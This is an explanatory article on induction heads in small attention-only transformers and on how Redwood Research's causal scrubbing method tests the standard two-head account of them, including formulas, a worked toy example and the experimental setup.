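# Causal scrubbing tests of the induction head hypothesis in small attention-only transformers

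## Induction heads and the standard account of how they work

An induction head is a component of a transformer language model that continues repeated text. If a passage contains token A followed by token B, and A appears again later, an induction head raises the probability of B as the next token. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described these heads in December 2021 and explained their behavior with a circuit of two attention heads in successive layers. This explanation became a standard example in mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a neural network's computations into a form people can understand.

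In December 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, tested the standard account of induction heads in one small model, using a method it named causal scrubbing. The account recovered only 35% of the improvement in prediction that the induction heads bring. Interpreting that figure requires knowing exactly what the account claims, which in turn requires a few facts about transformers.

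### How a transformer predicts the next token

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The surname "Dursley" from *Harry Potter*, for example, consists of the three tokens " D", "urs" and "ley". The model maps each token to a vector, the embedding, which is the starting value of the residual stream at that token's position. Each layer computes an output from the residual stream and adds it back, so after a few layers the vector at "ley" can also hold information about other tokens. After the final layer, a matrix called the unembedding turns the vector at each position into one score, or logit, per vocabulary item, and the model converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

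The usual measure of success is the next-token loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A lower loss is better. A probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11.

Attention heads are the only parts of a transformer that move information from one position to another. Each layer has several, which work in parallel and add their outputs to the residual stream independently. A head multiplies the residual stream vector $x$ at each position by three learned matrices, which yields a query, a key and a value:

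$$q_i = W_Q x_i, \qquad k_j = W_K x_j, \qquad v_j = W_V x_j$$

The dot product of the query at position $i$ with the key at position $j$ is the attention score. A softmax turns the scores for all positions up to and including $i$ into weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one, and these weights make up the attention pattern. To "attend" to a token is to give its position a large weight. The head then averages the values with these weights and multiplies by an output matrix:

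$$\text{output}_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

Queries and keys determine where a head moves information from, and values determine what information it moves. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) emphasizes this separation. It treats $W_Q^T W_K$ as a single matrix, the QK circuit, which describes the attention scores, and $W_O W_V$ as another, the OV circuit, which describes how a token affects the output once the head attends to it.

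### Why two attention layers and nothing else

Standard transformers alternate attention layers with MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of the parameters. Elhage and colleagues left out the MLPs because they had made little headway in understanding them, which they called a major weakness of their work. Without MLPs, and with the attention patterns held fixed, the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, if one ignores a normalisation step. The model is then a sum of paths from input to output that a researcher can write down and inspect one by one.

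Induction heads appear only in models with at least two layers. A model with no attention layers can use only the current token to predict the next one. A single attention layer adds what Elhage and colleagues called skip-trigrams, patterns such as "keep … in mind", in which an earlier token and the current one together favour a third. Such a model can also copy earlier tokens, but only to places where general statistics make them plausible. It cannot find the token that came after the previous "urs", because a first-layer head computes its attention score for "ley" from "ley" and the current token alone, and neither contains information about the token before "ley". A head in an earlier layer has to add that information at the position of "ley".

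A two-layer attention-only model is therefore the easiest setting in which the mechanism exists, so an explanation of the mechanism that does well in any model should do well in this one.

### The circuit on a repeated name

If a text opens with "Mr. Dursley was the director of a firm called Grunnings" and breaks off a few sentences later at "Mrs. Durs", the correct next token is "ley". Researchers number layers from zero, so the two layers are layer 0 and layer 1.

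A previous-token head in layer 0 attends, at most positions, to the position just before. At the first "ley" it attends to "urs" and copies information about "urs" into the residual stream at "ley". The vector there now holds both the embedding of "ley" and a record that the preceding token was "urs". The same thing happens throughout the text, so "director" carries a record of "the", and "firm" a record of "a".

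The induction head sits in layer 1. At the final token, the second "urs", it forms a query from the embedding of "urs". Its key matrix extracts the record of the preceding token, so the key at each position represents the token one place back. The query for "urs" therefore matches the key at "ley", and the head attends there. Elhage and colleagues describe this one-token shift in the keys as the central trick. If the current token has not occurred before, the head attends to the special start token at the beginning of the text and has little effect.

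The last step is copying. The value at "ley" comes from the embedding of "ley", and the head's OV circuit turns it into a higher logit for "ley". The identity of the attended token matters only in this step, since the attention score depends on the token before it, "urs". The mechanism therefore works for arbitrary pairs of tokens, without storing which tokens tend to follow which.

### Three claims about keys, queries and values

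The story leaves out a great deal that the architecture allows. By layer 1 the residual stream at every position is the sum of the token embedding and the outputs of all layer 0 heads, and an induction head can draw on any part of this sum for its queries, its keys and its values. Elhage and colleagues called these three possibilities Q-composition, K-composition and V-composition. The textbook hypothesis rules out nearly all of them:

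- **Keys** come only from the previous-token head, and so carry information only about the token one position back.
- **Queries** come only from the embedding of the present token.
- **Values** come only from the embedding of the attended token.

A little algebra shows how strong this is. Write the residual stream after layer 0 as $x = e + \sum_h o^h$, where $e$ is the embedding and $o^h$ the output of head $h$. Leaving normalisation and position aside, the attention score of an induction head is

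$$\Big(e_i + \sum_h o_i^h\Big)^{T} W_Q^T W_K \Big(e_j + \sum_h o_j^h\Big)$$

With twelve heads in layer 0, the product expands into 13 × 13 = 169 terms. The textbook hypothesis keeps only the term that pairs the embedding at $i$ with the previous-token head's output at $j$.

Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic presented the two-head circuit as the minimal way to build an induction head and added that real ones can be more complicated, for instance by matching on tokens further back. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, wrote that the matching relies on K-composition and "to a lesser extent" on Q-composition. The paper also credited the earlier work with a "near-complete account" of one- and two-layer attention-only models, and the circuit came to be taught in this more confident form. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of mechanistic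 interpretability, describes the two heads as a circuit "sufficient to implement the induction behaviour" in the small model and reserves more complex mechanisms for larger ones. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) is more cautious, saying that researchers have "often presumed" that the query depends on the current state and the key on the first layer's output.

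The question is whether the standard account is sufficient. In *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, Neel Nanda gives the continuation of repeated text as an example of a behaviour that can be localised to two heads, but warns in the same entry that almost all parts of a model normally contribute a bit. Determining whether the rest of an induction head's input contributes only "a bit" requires measurement, which a diagram of the circuit cannot provide.

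### A behaviour and a mechanism under one name

The two Anthropic papers used the term "induction head" in different senses. The first introduced it together with the mechanism just described. Olsson and colleagues conceded that this earlier definition was vague. They wanted to study models too large for their methods of reading weights, so they defined induction heads by behaviour. They fed the model a repeated sequence of random tokens. A head qualifies if it attends to the token that followed the earlier copy of the current token (prefix matching) and raises the attended token's logit (copying). Because the tokens are random, ordinary word statistics can't explain this behaviour.

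More than one mechanism can produce this behaviour. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a second one in GPT-2, an OpenAI model that adds information about position to the residual stream. In this mechanism, an earlier head attends from the current token to its previous copies and retrieves their position. The induction head then shifts this position forward by one and attends there. The earlier head's output feeds into the induction head's query, rather than its key as in the standard circuit. Models that keep positional information out of the residual stream, as Anthropic's small models do, cannot use this method.

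The behavioural label also covers heads that do different things on ordinary text. In a 40-layer model, Olsson and colleagues found a head that tracks words across English, French and German versions of a sentence. It scores 0.85 for prefix matching on random tokens, higher than a head that does literal copying (0.75). Saanum (2025), in *Not induction heads created equal*, examined induction heads in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B on prompts where a token had earlier been followed by several different tokens. Some heads preferred the latest successor, others the first, and some took into account which tokens had come before.

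In *Some common confusion about induction heads*, written after six months of interpretability research at Redwood, Alexandre Variengien suspects that many induction heads do complicated processing on natural text and fall back on induction when given random tokens, which offer no other pattern to exploit. He thinks the two-head circuit is probably the best short description of the heads in small models, but does not know whether it is mostly right with details missing or only a small part of what the heads do. He objects that people mix up the behavioural and mechanistic definitions of an induction head. They introduce the circuit, then cite the evidence that induction heads matter in large models, which leaves the impression that someone has found the circuit there. Lawrence Chan reports meeting the same confusion in *Behavioral and mechanistic definitions often confuse AI*. He explains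 that a correct mechanistic definition helps one predict how a head will respond to new data or to damage elsewhere in the model, much more than a behavioural definition does.

A test of the textbook hypothesis has to use the behavioural definition of an induction head. If induction heads were defined by the two-head mechanism, the claim that they work by that mechanism could not be false.

### The evidence for the account

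Elhage and colleagues began with the weights of one two-layer model. For each pair of a layer 0 head and a layer 1 head they measured how strongly the second can read what the first writes. For keys the measure was

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}}\, W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{late}} \rVert\, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{early}} \rVert}$$

less the value to be expected from random matrices of the same shape. The published diagram showed a single significant kind of composition, K-composition between several layer 1 heads and one layer 0 head, which attended mainly to the previous token. This was almost exactly the textbook picture. It was also partly the product of a software bug. The faulty code had measured something close to the specific link that an induction head should have with a previous-token head, and had filtered out other kinds of composition. In the corrected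 diagram that link remained as important as before, but two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attends to the last several tokens.

A second check used a sequence of random tokens repeated three times. As the theory predicted, the heads attended to the position just after the earlier copy of the current token. Elhage and colleagues called this "pretty strong evidence". It is strong evidence for the behaviour, but any mechanism that produces that behaviour would also pass the test.

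The third check tests the mechanism more directly. If the OV circuit copies tokens, its matrix should have mostly positive eigenvalues, since a positive eigenvalue means that some combination of tokens raises its own logits. The matrix in the key-matching term should also have mostly positive eigenvalues, because it has to give high scores when the two tokens are the same. All the induction heads scored near the maximum on both measures, and the way the researchers had selected the heads did not guarantee this. The paper acknowledges that positive eigenvalues do not prove copying. The test also covers only the term in the expansion that the theory singles out, so it can show that this term has the right form but not that the others are negligible.

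Elhage and colleagues tested values in a separate experiment. They froze the attention patterns and removed every path that runs through the OV circuits of two heads in turn. The loss changed little, which supports the third claim of the textbook hypothesis. They stressed that this result is not evidence about queries or keys.

Olsson and colleagues mainly studied how much induction heads contribute to in-context learning, which they measured as the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token of a text. Across 34 models, they found that this drop grew abruptly early in training, from less than 0.15 to roughly 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), in the same window in which induction heads formed. One-layer models, which cannot form induction heads, showed no such jump. The researchers then altered the architecture so that each key was a learned mixture of the keys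 at the present and the previous position. One-layer models with this change did acquire in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it sooner. This result bears more directly on the key claim than any other in the paper, since it shows that access to the previous token is enough for induction. It does not show what else an ordinary two-layer model puts into its keys.

Olsson and colleagues considered ablation, the removal of a component from a trained model, by far their strongest evidence. They ran more than 50,000 ablations across heads and stages of training, each time setting the output of one head to zero. In small attention-only models, almost all in-context learning appeared to come from the induction heads. This is good causal evidence that the heads matter, but it is little evidence about how they work, because zeroing a head removes its whole output, whatever inputs produced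 it. Ablating an induction head would raise the loss by the same amount even if its queries drew on three layer 0 heads as well as the embedding, contrary to the textbook hypothesis.

The main ablations could not reveal the circuit either. They removed a head's contribution to the outputs of later heads but deliberately preserved its contribution to their attention patterns, so an induction head kept attending to "ley" even with the previous-token head ablated. An experimenter has to keep the induction head running and change its inputs separately to find out whether "urs" reaches the key by that one route, and whether anything else reaches the key or the query.

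## How causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis into an experiment

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing*, a December 2022 post, introduced a method for changing a component's inputs separately while the component keeps running. In the basic operation, called resampling ablation, the experimenter runs the model on one input but replaces a component's activation (the vector it outputs) with its activation on another input from the dataset. A hypothesis about how the model works implies that many such replacements are harmless. Causal scrubbing derives these replacements mechanically from the hypothesis, makes them all in the same run, and measures how much the model's behaviour degrades. Before that, researchers had mostly judged interpretations by ad hoc methods, and checking one required a deep understanding of both the interpretation and the model.

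### The three parts of a hypothesis

The method explains a behaviour on a dataset $\mathcal{D}$. A function $f$ expresses the behaviour by assigning a number to each input. For a language model, an input $x$ consists of a text $z$ and the token $y$ that came next, and the number is the loss:

$$f(x) = \text{loss}(\text{model}(z),\, y)$$

The quantity to explain is the average $\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}[f(x)]$, in other words why the model's loss is as low as it is. A hypothesis about this is a triple $h = (G, I, c)$:

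- $G$ is a computational graph of the model. Its nodes are computations, its edges show which computation feeds into which, and its output equals $f$ on every input in the dataset.
- $I$ is a simpler graph, the interpretation. Its nodes usually compute something a person can understand, such as whether a number is greater than 3.
- $c$ is a map that pairs each node of $I$ with a node of $G$. Different nodes of $I$ go to different nodes of $G$, and wherever $I$ has an edge, $G$ must have the corresponding edge.

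Any node or edge of $G$ without a counterpart in $I$ is, under the hypothesis, unimportant for the behaviour.

The map $c$ only pairs nodes. It contains no rule for translating an activation vector into "yes" or "no", so a researcher can test a hypothesis without knowing how the model encodes the answer. Causal scrubbing tests whether, whenever two inputs give a node of $I$ the same value, their activations at the matching node of $G$ are interchangeable. This is a weaker claim than "this activation represents this feature". Redwood Research considers it strong enough for the hypotheses that interpretability researchers care about, but not strong enough to eliminate every wrong one.

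### Two kinds of permitted swap

The post explains the swaps with a toy model. Each input is three numbers and a true-or-false label, such as (5, 6, 7, True). Components A, B and C each read the numbers, and component D combines their outputs. Under the hypothesis, A computes whether the first number is greater than 3, B computes whether the second number is, and D computes whether at least one result is true. The third number and component C have no counterpart in $I$.

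One kind of swap uses inputs that are equivalent under $I$. For example, the first numbers in (5, 6, 7, True) and (8, 0, 4, True) both exceed 3, so if the hypothesis is right, A's activation on the second input can replace its activation on the first. The same is true of D, since each input has at least one number above 3 in the first two places. B's activation can't be replaced this way, because 6 is greater than 3 and 0 is not.

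The values in $I$ must agree exactly, so if a node of $I$ computes a continuous quantity, an input with almost the same value does not qualify. Redwood Research calls this an inconsistency in its approach, because in practice it accepts hypotheses that preserve performance only approximately.

The other kind of swap replaces unimportant inputs with ones from anywhere in the dataset. A receives all three numbers, but only the first matters, so the second and third can come from any other input. B's first and third numbers can also come from elsewhere, and C can run on a different input altogether.

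The post describes a hypothesis as an "intervention blacklist", meaning that the experimenter may make any swap the hypothesis does not rule out. A hypothesis is more specific if it treats more of the model as irrelevant and therefore permits more swaps. A hypothesis on which every detail of every activation matters permits no swaps and passes automatically, so a good score is impressive only if the hypothesis is specific.

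### From the output back to the input

The algorithm works backwards from the output. Whenever it needs an activation, it collects all the inputs in the dataset that could supply it under the hypothesis, picks one at random, and repeats the procedure for whatever feeds into that activation. In the toy model example below, the first two inputs come from the post, and the others are made up to complete the run.

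1. Draw a reference input, (5, 6, 7, True). The final loss will use its label, True.
2. The output needs D. On the reference input the value of D in $I$ is "yes", so draw any input on which it is also "yes", say (8, 0, 4, True). Everything that feeds into D now follows this new input.
3. D needs A, B and C. On (8, 0, 4, True) the value for A is "yes" and the value for B is "no". Draw an input with a first number above 3 for A, an input with a second number of 3 or less for B, and any input at all for C.
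4. A and B need their numbers. Each keeps the one number that matters to it and takes the other two from a fresh random input. C is unimportant, so it simply runs on the input drawn for it.
5. Compute A, B, C and D from these numbers, and then the loss.

| Draw for | Condition on the draw | Input drawn | Numbers the component reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | first or second number above 3 | (8, 0, 4, True) | none directly |
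| A | first number above 3 | (4, 1, 9, True) | 4 from this input |
| other numbers into A | none | (7, 2, 0, True) | 2 and 0 |
| B | second number 3 or less | (2, 3, 5, False) | 3 from this input |
| other numbers into B | none | (6, 9, 1, True) | 6 and 1 |
| C | none | (1, 1, 6, False) | 1, 1 and 6 |

A therefore runs on (4, 2, 0), B on (6, 3, 1) and C on (1, 1, 6). None of the numbers in the reference input reaches the output. If the hypothesis is right, D still outputs "yes" and the loss is unchanged. If A also responds to the second number, or D responds to C, the random replacements change the result.

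B's answer changes from "yes" on the reference input to "no" in the scrubbed run. The swap at D allows this because, under the hypothesis, only the combined answer matters from D onwards. Swapping A and B one at a time, each time for an equivalent input, would never produce this combination.

The algorithm repeats the procedure for many reference inputs and averages the results to get the scrubbed expectation $\mathbb{E}_{\text{scrubbed}}(h, \mathcal{D})$. Redwood Research uses the difference between this and the original average as a proxy for faithfulness, or how well the explanation matches what the model computes.

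If a node has several unimportant inputs, the algorithm takes their activations from the same random model input, then draws a new one for the next node. *Causal scrubbing: Appendix*, a companion post, considers four unimportant activations that feed into two nodes. One draw for all four, one draw per node and four separate draws are all reasonable, but they test slightly different hypotheses. More independent draws permit more combinations, so the hypothesis becomes more specific. Redwood did not draw separately for every unimportant activation because a model can be divided into nodes in different ways, and the samples would depend on the division.

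The companion post also proves in what sense the algorithm scrubs as much as it can. The values that arrive together at a node of $I$ keep the joint distribution they have on real data. Among all ways of choosing inputs that respect this constraint, the algorithm produces the one with maximum entropy, which is the most random. Let $u$ stand for the inputs to some node, $v$ for its output, and $w$ for the values on the other branches of the graph. Since $v$ is a function of $u$, the entropies $H$ satisfy

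$$H(u, w) = H(v, w) + H(u) - H(v) - \text{MI}(u; w \mid v)$$

where MI is the mutual information, a measure of dependence that is never negative. The constraint fixes $H(u)$ and $H(v)$. The algorithm chooses $u$ knowing only $v$, so $u$ has no further connection to $w$ and the last term is zero. If $H(v, w)$ was already as large as possible, $H(u, w)$ is too. Applying this step node by node, from the output back to the inputs, gives the theorem.

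### A copy of the input for every path

In the toy run, A and B receive different versions of the same three numbers. Causal scrubbing does this throughout the model by giving each path from input to output its own copy of the input, as if the graph were a tree whose branches never rejoin.

Testing hypotheses about induction heads requires a separate copy of an earlier head's output for each use. Under the textbook hypothesis, the output of the previous-token head matters for an induction head's keys but not for its queries or values. If the keys, queries and values shared one copy of that output, the experimenter would have to scrub it for all three or for none. With separate copies, the keys can use the previous-token head's output on the original text while the queries and values use its output on a different text.

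The drawback is that the number of paths grows quickly. If a signal can either pass through each of $n$ layers or skip it, there are $2^n$ paths, or more than a trillion for 40 layers. Redwood's code follows one path at a time without building the tree, but its running time can still grow exponentially with the size of the interpretation. Unimportant parts take little compute because they need only an ordinary run on a random input. In Redwood's other test case, a small transformer that checks whether parentheses balance, the full hypothesis combined up to 51 inputs in one run. Of these, 42 were for a single head, one for each position in the sequence. On a scale where the intact model scores 100%, two partial versions of the hypothesis recovered 88% and 84% of the performance, and the full version recovered 72%.

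Testing each part of a hypothesis separately can mislead, though it is simpler, as the toy model shows. On (5, 6, 7, True), replacing A's activation with a random one does no harm, because B still outputs "yes" and D needs only one "yes". Replacing B's activation alone is harmless for the same reason. Only replacing both reveals that the model needs at least one of them. In a later review posted under the Redwood Research article, one of the article's co-authors asked whether the recursive algorithm had been necessary. He guessed that it had, because the method is meant to give a single number for the whole explanation and he saw no way to get one without making every intervention at once.

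### Rewriting the model without changing it

$G$ can be any graph that gives the same output as the model on every input, even if it doesn't look like the usual diagram of the model. The companion post lists some common ways to rewrite the graph. If two paths use a component differently, researchers can duplicate it. If several components compute one feature, researchers can merge them into a single node, so that they always take their activations from the same input. To test whether a feature lies in some subspace of an activation, researchers can split the activation into its projection onto that subspace and the remainder.

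The most useful rewrite for approximate claims is the identity

$$a = b + (a - b)$$

Here $a$ is a component's true activation and $b$ is a researcher's estimate of it. The hypothesis treats $b$ as important and the error $a - b$ as unimportant. Causal scrubbing then computes $b$ on the original input $x$ and the error on some other input $x'$:

$$a_{\text{scrubbed}} = b(x) + a(x') - b(x')$$

The activation does not change if the estimate is perfect or is off by the same vector on every input, because the error from $x'$ then equals the error from $x$. Resampling the error does harm only if the error varies between inputs in a way that matters for the behaviour. Setting the error to zero would also penalise a constant offset that the rest of the model may rely on, and the companion post describes resampling the error as more informative. *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads*, which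 reports the experiments on the language model, applies the identity to layer 0 heads that attend to copies of the current token. The estimate $b$ is what such a head would output if it attended only to the current position.

The rule that $G$ must match $f$ allows rewrites that explain nothing. A lookup table of inputs and outputs is an exact rewrite of any model, and a function that always returns a loss of zero is an exact rewrite of a model that makes no errors. *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, an earlier draft by Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, describes this freedom to rewrite as "one of the biggest theoretical problems with this approach". The problem is small for the induction experiments because their rewrites only split the model's sums into parts that still use the model's own weights.

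### Why resample instead of deleting

Researchers usually test whether a component matters by setting its activation to zero (zero ablation) or to its average over the dataset (mean ablation). Redwood Research argues for resampling instead, and starts by asking what people mean when they call a component unimportant.

They could mean that the model makes no use of the activation whatsoever. The test for that would be to replace it with enormous numbers, and almost any component would fail. The more sensible claim is that the component may contribute something the rest of the model expects, such as vectors of a certain size, but no information about the present input that helps with the task. For a component with activation $m(x)$, this means

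$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\,x'}\big[f(x \text{ with } m(x') \text{ in place of } m(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[f(x)\big]$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent draws from the dataset. This equation is exactly the claim that resampling tests. The replaced activation has every property such activations normally have, apart from its connection to the input at hand.

Zero and mean ablation instead test how a slightly different model would perform without the component. The companion post identifies three ways this can go wrong. One is that zero and the mean may not resemble any activation that occurs in practice. For instance, if a component's activations lie on a ring, their mean lies in the empty middle, where training has done nothing to make the model behave sensibly.

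As a result, mean ablation can also misrepresent a module's importance. Suppose a module is irrelevant to some task, but setting its output to its mean happens to make the model's numerical answers larger. Mean ablation then increases the error on data where the model usually guesses too high, which makes the module look important, but reduces the error on data where the model usually guesses too low.

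The third problem is that zero and mean ablation remove variation on which the model may depend. For example, a model with three modules, M1, M2 and M3, is trained with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. The model normally uses M1 and M2, but when dropout switches off M2, it uses M3 instead and does almost as well. If the average activation of M2 is zero, zero and mean ablation both have the same effect as dropout. The model falls back on M3, and M2 appears to have done nothing. Under resampling, M2 stays active but provides information about the wrong input, which the model still uses, so performance drops considerably. Of the three methods, only resampling shows that the claim that M2 carries no relevant information is false. The companion post describes the example as somewhat unrealistic.

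Resampling a component's output can do more damage than deleting it, because the resampled component supplies wrong information at its usual strength. When Olsson and colleagues set the output of an induction head to zero, they measured how the model performs without the head, whereas resampling that output measures how the model performs with a head that promotes tokens from an unrelated text. The damage from resampling therefore doesn't measure how much the head would add to a model that never had it.

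Redwood Research makes a similar objection to causal tracing, a method that corrupts activations with random noise and restores them one at a time. Noise also produces activations the model never encounters, and may have no effect if it is small compared with the activation.

### The reduced form for induction heads

The induction experiments use only part of this framework. *Causal scrubbing: results on induction heads* omits the formal hypotheses on the grounds that they are "fairly trivial while also being cumbersome to work with". In each hypothesis, $I$ is the graph $G$ with some edges removed, and every node of $I$ computes the identity. The value of a node in $I$ is therefore the activation it stands for, rather than something simpler such as "yes" or "no".

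This eliminates the first kind of swap. Two texts are equivalent at a node only if they agree there in every detail, which almost never happens unless the texts are very short. The full method also runs short of matching texts whenever a hypothesis is detailed. Redwood Research gives the example of texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at positions 13, 46 and 234. Probably only one such text exists on the web, so no other text can supply a replacement activation.

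The second kind of swap resamples along every path that $I$ leaves out. In a simple case from Chan and colleagues, $I$ leaves out only the edge from layer 0 to the values of the induction heads. This hypothesis is only about which paths matter, not what the model computes along them.

The experiments also simplify the sampling by giving each example one partner sequence, another text that supplies all the replacement activations. Each example keeps the same partner in every experiment. Redwood did this to reduce noise when comparing experiments. Using one partner also makes the hypotheses less specific than sampling independently for each node would, and it keeps computation low because each example involves only two texts, however many paths the experimenter scrubs.

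For the textbook hypothesis, the scrubbed attention score of an induction head follows from the formula in the previous section. In the same notation and with the same simplifications, and with a tilde for values from the partner sequence, it is

$$\Big(e_i + \sum_h \tilde{o}_i^{\,h}\Big)^{T} W_Q^T W_K \Big(\tilde{e}_j + o_j^{\text{prev}} + \sum_{h \neq \text{prev}} \tilde{o}_j^{\,h}\Big)$$

The query keeps its own embedding, the key keeps the output of the previous-token head, and everything else comes from the partner sequence. With twelve layer 0 heads, the query and key each have 13 parts, so the attention score has 169 terms. One term takes both factors from the original text, 24 combine the two texts, and 144 come from the partner alone. Because there is only one partner, those 144 terms are the same as when the model reads the partner sequence by itself, and they can make the head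 attend to positions where that text repeats. If the textbook hypothesis is right, only the original term usefully guides the head, and the other 168 can change without raising the loss.

### Path patching and causal abstraction

In practice, the reduced test is a form of path patching, in which a researcher replaces what one component passes to another along a chosen path and leaves the other paths alone. Path patching can be used to measure what a single path contributes, whereas causal scrubbing requires the researcher to scrub every path the hypothesis leaves out. Full causal scrubbing can also test claims about what a node computes, as with the numbers above 3, because it allows swaps between inputs that share a value.

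Path patching is a type of interchange intervention, a technique from the theory of causal abstraction, which defines when a simple causal model correctly summarizes a more detailed one. According to Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations*, Geiger and collaborators developed the theory's foundations for neural networks in 2021 and 2022, building on proposals Beckers and Halpern made in 2019.

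An interchange intervention also replaces an activation with one from another input, but the researcher makes the corresponding change in the simple model too. In the toy example, the researcher runs the network on (1, 2, 7, False) and gives A the activation it has on (8, 0, 4, True). In $I$, the answer at A changes from "no" to "yes", and the answer at D changes with it. The hypothesis passes if the network's output changes in the same way. Causal scrubbing would never make this swap, because the two inputs give different answers at A. It makes only swaps that should have no effect if the hypothesis is true, so the average loss should always stay the same.

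Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, consider this a basic difference. Causal scrubbing uses the simple model only to select replacement inputs and never intervenes on it, so it establishes no correspondence between changes in the two models. They therefore class it as an ablation method, which tests whether a behaviour persists when an experimenter intervenes on every connection in the network. Their restatement of the algorithm also draws a new input for each unimportant connection, whereas Redwood's version draws one per node. The companion post explains that drawing inputs separately for each connection represents a more specific hypothesis, which may receive a different score.

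Interchange interventions usually check the output case by case, while causal scrubbing compares average losses. The companion post defends using the average by arguing that a model's outputs are partly noise, so matching every output would require explaining the noise, even for a randomly initialised network that does nothing interesting.

Neither approach is stricter than the other in every case. Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev (2023), in *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods*, compared the two and a third method and found that each accepts some hypotheses that at least one of the others rejects. Interchange interventions can detect when a hypothesis is wrong about the effect of changing a value, a change that causal scrubbing never makes. Causal scrubbing can give two later components different versions of the same activation, which an interchange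 intervention on the ordinary graph cannot do.

The choice matters less for the textbook hypothesis than it would for the toy model. The textbook hypothesis makes three claims, mostly about what an induction head does not use, and resampling tests such claims directly. Its positive part is the match between the current token and the record of the preceding one. An interchange intervention could test this by changing the record at "ley" from "urs" to another token and checking that the head stops attending there. The reduced form of causal scrubbing leaves the record intact, so it would give the same score to any other computation the head might perform on the same two inputs.

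## The model, the text and the score

Redwood tested the textbook hypothesis in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. Chan and colleagues give its hidden size as 256, so the residual stream at each position is a vector of 256 numbers. The model was trained on OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The smallest GPT-2 is much larger, with 144 heads as well as MLPs.

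With eight heads in layer 0 instead of twelve, the attention score of an induction head has 9 × 9 = 81 terms. In the test of the textbook hypothesis, one term is computed from the original text alone, 16 from both the original text and the partner sequence, and 64 from the partner sequence alone.

The model represents word order with a scheme called shortformer. Just before each attention layer, it adds a learned position vector to the inputs of the queries and keys, but not to those of the values. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), who appear to have used the same model in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, explain that position can influence where a head attends but never enters the residual stream. This rules out the position-based induction mechanism reported in GPT-2. It also means that a layer 0 head's output depends on which tokens the head attends to and how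 strongly, but not on their positions.

Every swap also preserves information about position, because the vector for a given position, such as the 40th, is the same in all texts. A scrubbed induction head therefore always has the right positions in its query and key, even if the tokens are wrong.

Two other details complicate the simple formulas. Layer norm rescales each residual stream vector to a standard size before each attention layer. When a scrubbed input mixes parts from two texts, layer norm acts on the mixture, so the swapped parts can affect the scale of the parts that stay. The model also has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, whereas GPT-2 uses one matrix for both. To copy "ley", the OV circuit therefore has to turn the token's input vector into a different output vector.

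### Choosing the heads by eye

Redwood labels each head by its layer and its number within the layer, both counted from zero, so head 1.5 is the sixth head of layer 1. To find the induction heads, the researchers ran the model on "Mrs. Dursley, Mr. Dursley, Dudley Dursley" and looked at the attention patterns of the eight heads in layer 1.

An attention pattern can be drawn as a square grid in which each row shows how one token divides its attention among the tokens up to and including itself. According to Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, an induction head should attend from a later "D" to an earlier "urs", and from a later "urs" to an earlier "ley", which produces a short diagonal streak wherever the name repeats. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 showed such streaks. For example, head 1.6 attended from the last "urs" in the text to an earlier "ley".

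The previous-token head's attention pattern should show a line just below the main diagonal, since every token attends to the one before it. Head 0.0 mostly fitted this description on a short news text about the footballer Luis Suarez, but it sometimes attended to the current token, as at " to", and from " Barcelona" it attended substantially to the start-of-text marker. Chan and colleagues say they chose the head by "eyeballing" the patterns.

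Researchers can also choose heads by a numerical score. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) follows this approach, which builds on the repeated random tokens of Olsson and colleagues. The prompt is a sequence of $N = 1000$ common tokens, repeated once. Write $a_{i,j}$ for the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. The $k$-th token of the second copy stands at position $N+k$, and an ideal induction head attends from there to position $k+1$. The induction score of a head is

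$$I = \frac{1}{N-1} \sum_{k=1}^{N-1} a_{N+k,\;k+1}$$

The score is the average attention from tokens in the second copy to the token that followed their first occurrence. A perfect induction head scores 1, and a head that spreads attention evenly over the whole prompt scores less than 0.001. Researchers can use the score to rank hundreds of heads and see how far each one falls short of the ideal.

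Inspection is a reasonable substitute when there are only eight candidate heads, but it could miss one that performs induction weakly. Redwood's experiments would not reveal the omission, because every layer 1 head other than 1.5 and 1.6 runs on the original text throughout. Whatever those other heads contribute is present in all the measurements, and the scores don't measure how they work.

Chan and colleagues call heads 1.5 and 1.6 induction heads for simplicity, but think they probably do other things as well. The experiments measure everything the two heads contribute to the prediction, so any other useful work they do counts against a hypothesis that covers only induction.

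### Selecting tokens that favour induction

The test texts were 300-token sequences from the validation set of OpenWebText, which is not used in training. Each text supplies many prediction examples, each consisting of the text up to some point, called the context, and the token that comes next. Redwood kept an example only if the last token of its context was on a whitelist of tokens after which induction tends to help.

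To build the whitelist, the researchers compared two simple ways of predicting the next token, neither of which involves the model. The bigram heuristic looks only at the current token A and gives each possible next token B the probability $p$ with which B follows A in general. The induction heuristic starts from the same probability and adjusts it according to what happened earlier in the text. Let $m$ be the number of earlier occurrences of A that were followed by B, and $n$ the number that were followed by something else. The adjusted probability $p'$ satisfies

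$$\log \frac{p'}{1-p'} = \log \frac{p}{1-p} + \beta\,(m - n)$$

Each side is the log-odds of B. Each earlier match adds $\beta$ to it and each mismatch subtracts $\beta$. The researchers choose the value of $\beta$.

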